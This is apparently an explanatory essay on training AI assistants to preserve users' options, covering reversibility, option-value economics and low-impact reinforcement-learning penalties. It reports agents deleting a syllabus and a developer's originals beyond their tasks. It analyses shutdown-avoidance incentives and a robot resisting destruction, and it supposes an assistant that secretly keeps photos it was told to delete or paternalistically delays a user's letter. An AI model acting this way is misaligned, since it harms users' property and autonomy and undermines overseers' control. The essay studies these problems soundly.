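# Training AI assistants to keep users' future options open

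## What does it mean to keep a user's options open?

An AI assistant acts or advises on behalf of one person, its user. Many assistants now edit files, send messages, make bookings and cancel contracts, and some of these actions prevent the user from doing things they could otherwise still have done. Researchers in AI safety have long studied "low-impact" agents, which complete a task while disturbing little else. That work led to a proposal to train assistants to prefer actions that leave the user's options open. An option, in this sense, is an outcome the user could still bring about from the present situation. A person's option set is all the options they have at a given moment.

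In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's assistant Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. It changed no page numbers, though it had found one wrong reference, between pages 484 and 485 according to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026). Baude later recovered every file from Dropbox, a cloud storage service.

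Claude admitted the deletion before Baude had noticed it, and the news reports translate its message in two ways. In PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), Claude says the files cannot be restored. In Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude says they have not been restored yet and asks whether Baude can recover them through Dropbox or wants Claude to try. The Chinese version fits what happened next. It also describes a much smaller loss, which was small because Dropbox happened to have a copy.

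According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer lost 48,218 working files in September 2026. He had told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. But the test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals, and while cleaning up, Claude Code followed them and deleted the files in under two minutes. It also deleted the stored copies and history inside Git, the system programmers use to return to earlier versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The only source for the story is the developer's own Reddit post, which is no longer online.

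A chatbot's mistake is usually a wrong statement, which the user can discard. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent's mistake, which changes something outside the conversation. In a task with many steps, an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, so the harm can extend well beyond the action's direct effects.

### Maya's move

Maya is moving to another city and asks her AI assistant to arrange the move. The assistant has to give notice on her lease, book a van and wipe an old laptop she plans to give away. Suppose the van company keeps half the price if she cancels, and the laptop holds the only copy of some of her files.

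| Step | What it takes to undo it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the notice letter, or put old files in the laptop's trash folder | A few seconds and nobody's help | Reversible |
| Book the van | Half the price of the van | Costly to reverse |
| Give notice on the lease | The landlord's consent, which gets harder to obtain once he has found a new tenant | Costly to reverse, later perhaps irreversible |
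| Erase the laptop with no copy elsewhere | Nothing brings the files back | Irreversible |

An action counts as reversible if someone can undo its effects later with little difficulty relative to what is at stake. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. Undoing the van booking takes money, undoing the lease takes another person's cooperation, and undoing nearly anything takes time. If the van firm kept only a few pounds, the booking would move up a row.

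People who build agents classify actions more finely. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes: actions that change nothing, such as reading a file; reversible actions, which have an exact inverse; compensable actions, which have no inverse but allow an acceptable repair, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee; and irreversible actions, where no repair exists or the repair costs too much. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class just below irreversible for damage that takes another person, an outside process or unbounded effort to repair. Maya's lease seems to fit clearly in this class.

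Papers disagree on whether sending the notice letter is irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi treat any content deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, since no backup can undo a disclosure, which would put the letter in their top class. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) classifies a mistaken notification the same way. The two rules track different losses. If the landlord agrees, Maya can stay in her flat, but he will still know that she wanted to leave.

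Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Baude's files seem to have met all three. The developer's files failed the first condition, at least as far as Git's record went. Maya's lease fails the second once the letter arrives, because restoring it then requires the landlord's consent.

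Undoing an agent's work also gets harder with time, because other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. After the agent's edit, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A merge that compared the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but when both edits touched the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. If Maya's sister adds to the packing list after the assistant has rearranged it, going back to yesterday's list loses her additions.

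Circumstances matter as much as the kind of action. When the same two researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. This makes labels hard to settle. Sufi rated 148 software tools with the help of AI suggestions, and only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels in their registry, while 67 were higher. A single coauthor's review can't measure how far independent judges would agree, but it suggests that the definitions leave a good deal of room for interpretation.

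Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". Once an agent has done something irreversible, it can reach fewer outcomes, and better planning cannot recover the lost ones. Their formal result follows almost directly from how they define the four classes, so it is more a clear statement of the problem than a discovery. In practice, the remaining remedies are to use tools whose actions can be undone, such as a booking service that accepts cancellations, and to do irreversible steps as late as possible. An assistant that erases the laptop last gives Maya the most time to change her mind.

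But waiting can also close off options. Suppose Maya's lease renews for a year unless she gives notice by 30 June. An assistant that holds back her letter past that date, waiting until she is quite sure, has closed off her option of leaving that summer. Both scales classify only actions, so an assistant that relied solely on such a scale would treat delay as harmless. On 30 June, no choice keeps every option open, because sending the letter risks losing the flat and not sending it ties her to the flat for another year.

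### Three versions of the proposal

"Keep the user's options open" can mean at least three things, and they differ a lot in what they ask of an assistant.

The most modest answer is *restraint*, which means not destroying options unless the task requires it. When Claude deleted a syllabus while renumbering pages, the deletion was a side effect, a change the assistant causes that the task did not call for. Restraint rules out side effects that leave the user with fewer options. It takes little insight into the user's life, but it does take a view of what the task requires, which can be unclear. Maya's request to clear her laptop means removing her files from it, but doesn't settle whether they should be permanently deleted.

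*Preference* goes further. Among several ways of doing the task, the assistant picks the one that leaves the user more options. It copies the files to a drive before erasing them, or it chooses a van that Maya can cancel without charge over one that she can't. Copying takes time, and the refundable van may cost more. In return, the user gets option value, the expected gain from being able to decide later, when she knows more.

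With *enlargement*, the assistant tries to give the user options she did not have. It might ask the landlord to give Maya a fortnight to withdraw her notice, or get her onto the waiting list for a second flat that she never mentioned. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works out how a robot with this kind of aim would behave in simple mathematical models. A robot that only maximised empowerment (how much a person's actions can determine what happens later, measured in bits) would offer people as many choices as possible. Because it takes no account of human error, it would also have no reason to ask for confirmation, the user's explicit approval of a particular action before the assistant takes it. The paper's own objective accounts for error, and leads the robot to offer only a short list of choices and to bind itself to promises that people can plan around. These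 results are derived from toy models, not observed behaviour, but they show that adding options can quickly stop being helpful.

An assistant could practise restraint perfectly, never closing off a user's options, without trying to enlarge them, for example by looking for a refundable van booking. Evidence that restraint has few drawbacks doesn't show whether enlargement does, and an objection to enlargement may not apply to restraint. The sections that follow therefore treat the three senses of keeping options open separately.

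### Terms from reinforcement learning

Much of the research on this behaviour uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number for the results, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, for example that Maya's lease is running, she has no van, and the laptop is full. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as erasing the laptop, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this rule. A *reward function* gives a number to each state or action and so defines what training pushes the agent to pursue.

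The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The *Q-value*, $Q(s,a)$, is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy after that:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards.

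With invented numbers for the laptop example, the reward function gives 10 for a cleared laptop, subtracts 1 for the trouble of copying the files first, and gives 20 if Maya later asks for an old tax record and the assistant can produce it. The chance that she will ask is one in ten. With $\gamma = 1$, erasing at once has a Q-value of 10, because the tax record is gone and no further reward is possible. Copying first gives a reward of $-1$ and leads to a state worth $10 + 0.1 \times 20 = 12$, so its Q-value is 11, and the best policy is to copy first.

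If the reward function leaves out the tax record, erasing at once is still worth 10 and copying first is worth 9, so the best policy destroys the files. The learning has worked as intended, but whoever wrote the reward function left out something Maya might want, and nobody can list everything she might want. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), one of the low-impact methods, addresses this by penalising actions that change how much reward the agent could still collect under *other* reward functions, such as one for producing tax records.

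Maya's assistant is a *language-model agent*, a large language model (a program that predicts text) connected to tools that let it carry out multi-step plans in the world. Its developers first train the model on a vast amount of text. They then *fine-tune* it, training it further on a smaller set of examples or by reinforcement learning, until it behaves like an assistant. The action is the next message or tool call, and the policy is the model together with the procedure that picks its output.

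The textbook picture fits worst in its treatment of the state, because the model has to infer the state from the text it is given. Claude Code did not recognise the 614 folders as pointers to the developer's originals. An agent with a very large penalty for losing those originals could have made the same mistake, because its representation of the situation would not have included the risk to them.

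### Obedience, refusal and shutdown

People sometimes confuse keeping options open with three other ideas, the closest of which is obedience. In Baude's case the two lead to the same behaviour, because an assistant that did only what he asked would have left the syllabus alone. They differ when following the user's instruction would close an option. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that maximises the satisfaction of a user's expressed wishes will reinforce momentary impulses, including ones the user would later reject. If Maya, tired and angry at midnight, tells her assistant to delete every photograph of a former partner, an obedient assistant deletes them for good. An assistant that prefers to keep options open moves them out of sight or asks her first. If she repeats the instruction the next morning, it should delete them, because a person can also reasonably want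 to be able to close an option for good.

Refusing harmful requests is less closely related to keeping a user's options open. Whether an assistant should refuse usually depends on how a request would affect someone, often a bystander, meaning a person the assistant's actions affect but whom it does not serve. Maya may lose a great deal by erasing her own laptop, though this harms nobody else. Forging a reference for her next landlord might give her more flats to choose from, but an assistant should still decline to do it.

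Accepting shutdown concerns the agent's own options rather than the user's. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses "optionality" to mean that the agent is in a state from which it can still achieve more future goals. Shutdown leaves fewer goals achievable, so an agent with an unfinished goal has a reason to avoid it, even if the agent has no interest in power for its own sake. The theorems behind this average over many possible goals, so they support the claim that the incentive is typical but don't prove it for any particular goal. An assistant that learned to keep options open, but not whose options, could end up protecting its own.

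Making the human's options the assistant's objective does not fully remove the difficulty. In the analysis in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot lets people pause it but prevents its own destruction, presumably because a destroyed robot can do nothing more for anyone's options. An assistant built on that objective might resist if Maya wanted to get rid of it permanently.

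## When is an open option worth its cost to the user?

An open option is worth nothing to a user who will never want it, and keeping it open usually takes money or time. In the 1970s, economists began to work out when keeping an option open is worthwhile, starting with land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied when to develop wilderness, and Henry, a French economist, published much the same result that year.

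### Irreversibility, uncertainty and news

In a simple cost-benefit analysis, a planner compares the expected value of developing the land now with that of preserving it for ever, and chooses the option with the higher value. Arrow, Fisher and Henry argued that this comparison is biased towards development when three premises hold.

An option can be worth keeping open when the act that would close it is irreversible. If a landowner clears an old forest for farmland, she can't get that forest back, but if she waits, she can still clear it next year. If clearing were easy to undo, she could clear the forest now and restore it later if she had made a mistake.

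The outcome is uncertain. An owner who knew exactly what the forest was worth could settle the matter today.

The case for keeping an option open assumes that new information will arrive before the later decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, states that there is nothing to gain from delay if delay can't resolve the ignorance.

An owner who clears a forest today gives up the chance to use what she learns tomorrow. Simply comparing clearing with preserving the forest forever leaves out this loss. Clearing has to beat waiting, which is a harder test than beating permanent preservation, because an owner who waits can still preserve the forest afterwards. The argument doesn't rely on a dislike of risk, so it also applies to someone who cares only about the average outcome.

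Maya's lease meets all three premises. She has a 70% chance of getting the job in the new city, and the employer will answer in two weeks. If she gets the job, giving notice today gains her 1,000 pounds, mostly rent she would otherwise pay on an empty flat. If she doesn't, she has given up her home and loses 2,000 pounds. Waiting for the answer cuts the possible gain to 600 pounds.

| Choice | Job confirmed (0.7) | Job falls through (0.3) | Expected value |
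|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice today | +1,000 | −2,000 | +100 |
| Wait for the answer, then decide | +600 | 0 | +420 |
| Wait, hear nothing, give notice anyway | +600 | −2,000 | −180 |
| Never give notice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better for her than giving notice today. It avoids an expected loss of 0.3 × 2,000 = 600 and gives up an expected 0.7 × 400 = 280, which leaves her 320 better off. A simple analysis would favor giving notice today because +100 is better than 0.

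Now suppose the employer won't answer until after she has to decide. Giving late notice without having heard back would lose her 180 on average, so she would never do it, and waiting is worth 0. Giving notice today is still worth 100, so it is now the best choice. If an assistant held back the letter out of general caution, she would miss out on that 100.

Economists measure what waiting adds in two ways, which Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, carefully separates. Write $A$ for the value of acting now, $W_{\text{news}}$ for the value of waiting and then deciding with the news, $W_{\text{blind}}$ for the value of waiting and then deciding without it, and $W_{\text{never}}$ for the value of never acting. The *quasi-option value*, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry's work, is the value of the news to someone who waits:

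$$QOV = W_{\text{news}} - W_{\text{blind}} = 420 - 0 = 420$$

The *Dixit–Pindyck option value*, named after two economists who studied business investment, is what a person gains from being allowed to wait at all:

$$DPOV = \max(A, W_{\text{news}}) - \max(A, W_{\text{never}}) = 420 - 100 = 320$$

The difference matters because the quasi-option value can be positive when waiting is a mistake. If two weeks' delay cut Maya's gain to 100 instead of 600, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, and the quasi-option value would also be 70. She should still give notice today, because that is worth 100. The Dixit–Pindyck value would be zero. Traeger's rule for acting now adds a third term for the chance to act later without news, but the terms cancel, and the rule simplifies to acting now if $A$ exceeds $W_{\text{news}}$.

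The advice is sensitive to the inputs. With the original gain of 600, Maya should give notice at once if she is more than 83% sure of the job. Waiting can also be worthwhile even if the employer's answer might not arrive in time. If the chance that it arrives within the two weeks is $q$, whatever the answer is, waiting is worth $420q$, which is more than 100 once $q$ passes about 24%.

The 2,000 is probably the least reliable number. If Maya could easily find another flat and stood to lose only 500, giving notice today would be worth 550, and waiting would still be worth 420. The OECD chapter describes a similar finding about forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly. Favoring open options won't make up for an assistant's bad estimate of the stakes.

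If the employer answers after 30 June, when Maya's lease renews, the cost of waiting also includes another year's rent. The OECD chapter describes a similar trade-off in climate policy, where a government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse.

People seem to value waiting for more information. *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect* reports that subjects who expected more information took more reversible positions, as Henry's theory predicts. The OECD chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents wanted compensation for committing now instead of learning more for a year, and the amount was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The sample was small and the payment was hypothetical.

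The theory applies most clearly to all-or-nothing acts, like sending a notice letter. When people can choose how much to commit, the preference for more reversible positions may not hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this preference holds more widely than economists had thought, but not for people who are very unwilling to let their consumption vary from one period to the next.

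### The price of a refundable van

Besides waiting, a user can stay flexible by paying for it. Suppose Maya can hire a van for 300 with no refund, or for 400 with a full refund if she cancels. If $c$ is the chance that she cancels, the cheap van costs her 300 whatever happens, and the refundable one costs $400(1-c)$ on average. The refundable van is therefore cheaper on average when $c$ is above 25%.

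Before the employer answers, the chance that Maya cancels is at least 30%, so the refundable van costs at most 280 on average and is slightly better value. Once the job is confirmed, the chance might be 5%. The refundable van then costs 380 on average, which is 80 more than the non-refundable one, and Maya is unlikely to claim the refund if the assistant books it anyway.

If vans will still be available at the same price in two weeks, she can do better by waiting to book. She then pays 300 only if the job comes through, which is 210 on average. Waiting and refunds both protect her against the job falling through, so an assistant that paid for both would be buying the same protection twice. An assistant with a general preference for open options could easily do this, because each purchase looks sensible on its own.

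### Kreps's theorem

These calculations require a list of what Maya might learn and how likely each possibility is, which often nobody can provide. She may want to keep her old flat available for a month without being able to name what would make her go back. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, instead took a person's preferences between option sets as given and asked what they imply about that person's view of the future.

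Let $Z$ be a finite set of final outcomes, and let $x$, $y$ and $w$ be option sets, each containing at least one outcome from $Z$. Maya will later pick one outcome from whichever set she has. Write $x \succeq y$ if she likes facing $x$ at least as much as facing $y$, and $x \sim y$ if she is indifferent. Kreps assumed that:

1. She can compare any two option sets, and her comparisons are consistent: if $x \succeq y$ and $y \succeq w$, then $x \succeq w$.
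2. A set is at least as good as any of its subsets: if $x \supseteq y$, then $x \succeq y$.
3. If adding $y$ to $x$ gains her nothing, it still gains her nothing when she has other options too: if $x \sim x \cup y$, then $x \cup w \sim x \cup y \cup w$ for every $w$.

The theorem states that her preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a finite set $S$ of possible future states of mind, and a function $U$ giving the worth of each outcome in each state, such that she ranks option sets by

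$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{z \in x} U(z, s)$$

She behaves as if she will find out what she wants and then pick the best available option, and as if she were adding up the results over all the preferences she might turn out to have.

Suppose Maya might love the new city or be homesick. A new flat is worth 10 to her if she loves the city and 2 if she is homesick, while her old flat is worth 4 if she loves the city and 8 if she is homesick. Each flat alone scores 12 when the two cases are added. Having both available scores 10 + 8 = 18, because she can choose the better flat in each case. If she already knew how she would feel, having both would be worth no more to her than having only the flat she preferred.

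Kreps's theorem describes how someone who prefers flexibility values sets of options. It doesn't prove that flexibility is good, because its second condition assumes that a larger set is never worse. That condition leaves out anyone who fears temptation or finds choosing a burden. The formula also assumes that the person will choose well when the time comes.

The formula also can't be used to work out how likely Maya thinks each state is, since doubling a state's probability has the same effect as doubling all the values in it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, used a richer collection of option sets to identify the possible future preferences almost uniquely, and allowed for people sometimes preferring commitment. An assistant that watched Maya pay for refundable bookings could infer that she values flexibility, but it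 would need much more evidence to know what she is worried about.

### Uncertain about herself, or uncertain to her assistant

Kreps's formula describes a person who doesn't yet know what she will want. An assistant is often uncertain because the user, like Maya, knows what she wants but hasn't told it.

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to clear a laptop. She may already know whether she wants the files moved to the trash or permanently deleted, and the assistant can find out by asking, which takes little of her time. But she can't know today whether she will need an old tax record in three years. Asking her won't settle that, though keeping a copy might help.

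An assistant that confuses these cases will make two kinds of mistakes. It might pay for a refundable van booking because it doesn't know whether Maya's plans are firm, when she could have told it that she signed the job contract yesterday. Or it might ask, "Are you sure you'll never need these files?" and treat her yes as proof that she won't.

Maya might well be wrong about that. Ahn and Sarver compare the option sets people choose with the choices they make later, and work out mathematically how the two would relate if a person foresaw her future tastes correctly, and if she overlooked some of them completely. A person who overlooks a future taste will undervalue flexibility. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, cites psychological research that people typically underestimate how much they will change, and concludes that we have better reason than we think to keep future choices.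 This is a good reason for an assistant to mention a refund or a backup that Maya hasn't thought of, but it is harder to say whether it is a reason to overrule her.

### Choice for its own sake

The discussion so far treats options as useful for getting good outcomes, but many philosophers think choice is also valuable in itself. Suppose Maya's landlord ends her lease on the day she would have left anyway. She ends up in the same place, but on this view she has still lost something because she didn't choose to leave. Gustafsson (2020) argues against this view in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He sets out five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they can't all be true together. One of the conditions is that a set of options has some of this value whenever rational people could disagree about which option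 in it is best.

Schmidt describes how options, like money, can be useful even to someone with no particular use in mind, because they can help with whatever she later wants. They also let people experiment and find out what they like. This gives an assistant a reason to be careful with Maya's options even when it can't name the one she will use, and that reason may be enough without settling whether choice has value of its own.

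In his 1982 article *Is more choice better than less?*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected the assumption that, because nobody has to take an extra option, having it can't make anyone worse off, as the lecture note *Dworkin on Choice* explains. He replied that an option can change a person's situation even if she never takes it. She has to spend time considering it, and other people can hold her responsible for turning it down.

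An option can also do harm because everybody gets it. In his theory of justice, John Rawls argued that people would want the widest possible basic liberties because they could always decline to use them. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) reports Dworkin's reply that other people get the liberty too, and I may reasonably object to what they do with it. Green's class also discussed cases where control over your own information is bad for you. Suppose every applicant for a flat can send the landlord their full bank records with one click. Maya can decline, but once most applicants share their records, not sharing looks like she has something to hide, so she was better off when nobody could send them.

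Schmidt replies that Dworkin's cases show one person worse off for a time, which doesn't show that societies should stop expanding choice. That seems right about societies, but it is less help to an assistant, which acts in individual cases that could easily be like Dworkin's. The fact that choice is good for people on the whole wouldn't alone justify offering Maya a dozen flats she didn't ask about.

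### Reasons to close an option

People sometimes gain by having fewer options. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that this can happen in bargaining. If Maya convinces a seller that she cannot pay more than 200 for a sofa, he may accept 200, but if he knows she could pay 300, he has a reason to hold out. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), studied people who bind themselves against their own later weakness, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

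There is good field evidence that some people want to restrict their own future choices. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes an experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines, which offered an account that clients couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its only added feature. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, whom they had randomly assigned to an offer of the account, a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, or no contact. Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted. Women whose survey answers showed impatience now but patience later were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept.

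After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos more in the group offered the lock than in the group with no contact, a difference equal to about 81% of what clients had saved before the trial but significant only at the 10% level. The average difference from the group that received the encouraging visit was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the 411-peso result alone doesn't show whether the lock or the encouragement raised savings. A less noisy measure suggests that the lock itself helped. People offered it were 6.4 percentage points more likely than the encouraged group to increase their savings by over 20%, a difference significant at the 1% level.

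Perhaps more tellingly, 110 of the accounts with a chosen date had unlocked by the end of the year, and clients left the money in 109 of them. Some of this may be indifference, since half of all the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always want their options back.

Clients could withdraw from the account early if they brought documents proving a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and Maya would have qualified.

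An open option can also leave people less fond of what they chose. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, taught Harvard students to take and print photographs, then asked each of them to keep one of two favourite prints and give up the other. Some students could swap the prints within a few days. The experimenter told others that the rejected print would be sent to England that night. Students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept than students who could. Other students, asked to predict how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

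Only 25 students supplied the data on actual feelings, and they knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those who couldn't may have chosen more carefully. A second study ruled out that explanation by having students pick one of two art posters before they learned whether they could exchange it. The chosen poster rose by an average of 0.7 places in a ranking of nine among the 14 students who couldn't exchange it, and hardly moved among the 15 who could. Gilbert and Ebert described the two arrangements to another group, and most preferred being able to exchange the poster.

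The samples are small and the results only just reach statistical significance. Liking a poster a little more is also a minor benefit compared with the harm of losing a home. If the effect is real, I expect it to matter most for small choices between similar things, which might include Maya's choice of sofa. Spending a fortnight comparing her sofa with the one she didn't buy could leave her less happy with it, and an assistant that keeps reminding her of the return period would prolong the comparison.

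People may also give up too much to keep options open. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had players earn money by clicking in virtual rooms behind three doors. In some versions, a door disappeared if a player ignored it for long enough. Players then spent effort and money to keep doors available, even when the rooms behind them seemed of little interest. They kept doing so even when they had experience with the game and information about the payoffs. The last of the four experiments suggested that they disliked losing a door more than they valued flexibility. If so, an assistant that inferred from people's behaviour how much they value open options would overestimate it.

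Choice overload is the best-known objection and rests on the weakest evidence. In Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper's study (2000), a display of 24 jams attracted more shoppers than a display of 6, but far fewer of them bought any. In Iyengar's chocolate study, people who faced the larger selection found choosing harder but also reported enjoying it significantly more, according to Reason (2004). People given a chocolate the experimenter had picked were much less satisfied than those who picked their own, according to Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005).

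Later studies of choice overload have had mixed results. Schmidt describes a 2010 meta-analysis of 50 studies by Scheibehenne and colleagues that found an average effect of virtually zero. Some of the studies found that more choice made things worse, some found no effect, and some found that it helped. In 2015 Chernev and colleagues proposed four conditions that explain when overload occurs, such as a difficult task or a person who doesn't know what she likes. Most of this research measures feelings shortly after a single purchase, so we can learn little from it about larger decisions.

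When overload happens, it comes from having to look through options. Maya can have a refund clause and a backup drive without ever thinking about either. So this evidence counts mainly against enlargement, where the assistant gives her new options to consider, and hardly at all against restraint.

### When the user asks for something irreversible

Suppose Maya tells her assistant to give notice today, before the employer has answered. By the figures above, this costs her 320 on average. The assistant should tell her that the answer is due in two weeks and that waiting would cost her 400 at most. If she still tells it to send the letter, it should. The calculation assumed that her decision depends on the employer's answer, but she may have decided to leave whether or not she gets the job. The 2,000 was also the assistant's guess about her life.

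If she hasn't expressed a view and only asks for a van, the refundable one is a sensible default while her job is in doubt. But if she asks for the cheap one and the assistant books the refundable one, it has spent an extra 100 of her money to follow its own opinion.

A request for a binding commitment needs more care at the start. Maya might ask her assistant to lock away 2,000 for the deposit on a flat and to refuse if she later asks for it. An assistant that always kept a way out would be useless to her here, because she wants the way out removed. Her assistant should agree with her, while she is calm, on how long the lock lasts and what counts as an emergency. If she later asks for the money, it can apply the terms she set rather than decide by itself that she shouldn't have it. A delay of a day or two before release would often be enough to defeat an impulse, and she could still get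 the money if her circumstances had changed.

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices, against her will, for her own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave people alone in matters that affect only themselves, though he allowed stopping a man from stepping onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe. The same exception applies if Maya orders the laptop erased because she thinks her files are in the cloud, but the assistant can see that the upload failed. It should stop, tell her, and then let her decide.

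The philosopher Sarah Conly rejects Mill's position, arguing that people reason so badly that their free choices often defeat their own goals, and that governments should in many cases stop them from acting on those choices. Even if she is right about governments, her argument doesn't transfer easily to an assistant. Citizens can read a law and campaign to repeal it, but an assistant that overrules Maya does so in private, based on its own estimate of what she will regret, and she may never find out.

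The aim of preserving options makes this temptation worse. Schmidt points out that stopping someone from smoking can increase her freedom over her whole lifetime, because she has no options after she dies. That may be a fair point about public policy, which is his subject. But an assistant that applied the same reasoning to Maya could find grounds to interfere with her drinking and her motorbike, and arguably with her having children, since all of these can close off many options.

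An assistant that keeps an option open against the user's wishes is hardest to notice when it appears to obey. Suppose Maya asks it to destroy some old photographs and confirms that she understands they will be gone for good. The assistant deletes them but secretly keeps a copy in case she changes her mind. Maya wanted the photographs not to exist, and the assistant has taken that option from her while letting her believe they are gone. Yet by any count of her options she is better off, because she could still get the pictures back.

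## How do low-impact methods make an agent preserve options, and whose options are they?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers studying low-impact agents developed several formulas for counting what an agent can still do. The formulas were meant to handle reward functions that leave out most of what people care about, like the one that omitted Maya's tax record. In one example, a robot earns reward for carrying a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the shortest path because the reward function doesn't account for vases.

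Low-impact methods add one general term to the reward, based on what the agent could still do after acting, instead of penalising each kind of damage separately. Breaking a vase rules out every future task that involves the vase, so it lowers the agent's reward even if the designer never thought about vases. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a game with many rounds, in which the designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice a mistake and write a better one. The better function is no use if the agent has already destroyed the things it refers to. Turner told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, that he wanted an agent that could be unaware of its true goal and "still come out on top in a sense".

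### Relative reachability

A simple way to protect options is to penalise an agent when it can no longer get back to where it started. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that this penalty doesn't grow with the amount of damage. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the starting state, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking ninety-nine more vases adds nothing to it. An assistant clearing Maya's laptop would incur the maximum penalty as soon as it permanently deleted one temporary file.

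Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state the agent might want to reach. It first measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state two steps away scores about 0.98, a state four steps away scores about 0.96, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$ and averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

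$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty, where $\beta$ is a weight the designer picks. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it now incurs a larger penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On one board, a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Either push makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent with the older penalty took the quick route. An agent with the relative reachability penalty pushed the box aside.

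The formula doesn't specify the baseline, and a poor choice creates new problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every change in the world, including changes other people make. In a test modelled on a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off a conveyor belt before it could reach a hungry customer, because once he ate it, the agent could no longer reach any state that contained the dish. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

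The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. But on another board, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline for as long as it stood there. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. Maya's assistant might similarly send her notice letter, take the credit, and then write to the landlord to withdraw the notice.

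Turner and colleagues proposed a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. Some effects are delayed, so the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of this baseline when they revised their paper in 2019. Relative reachability did well on all three boards with this variant.

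### Future tasks

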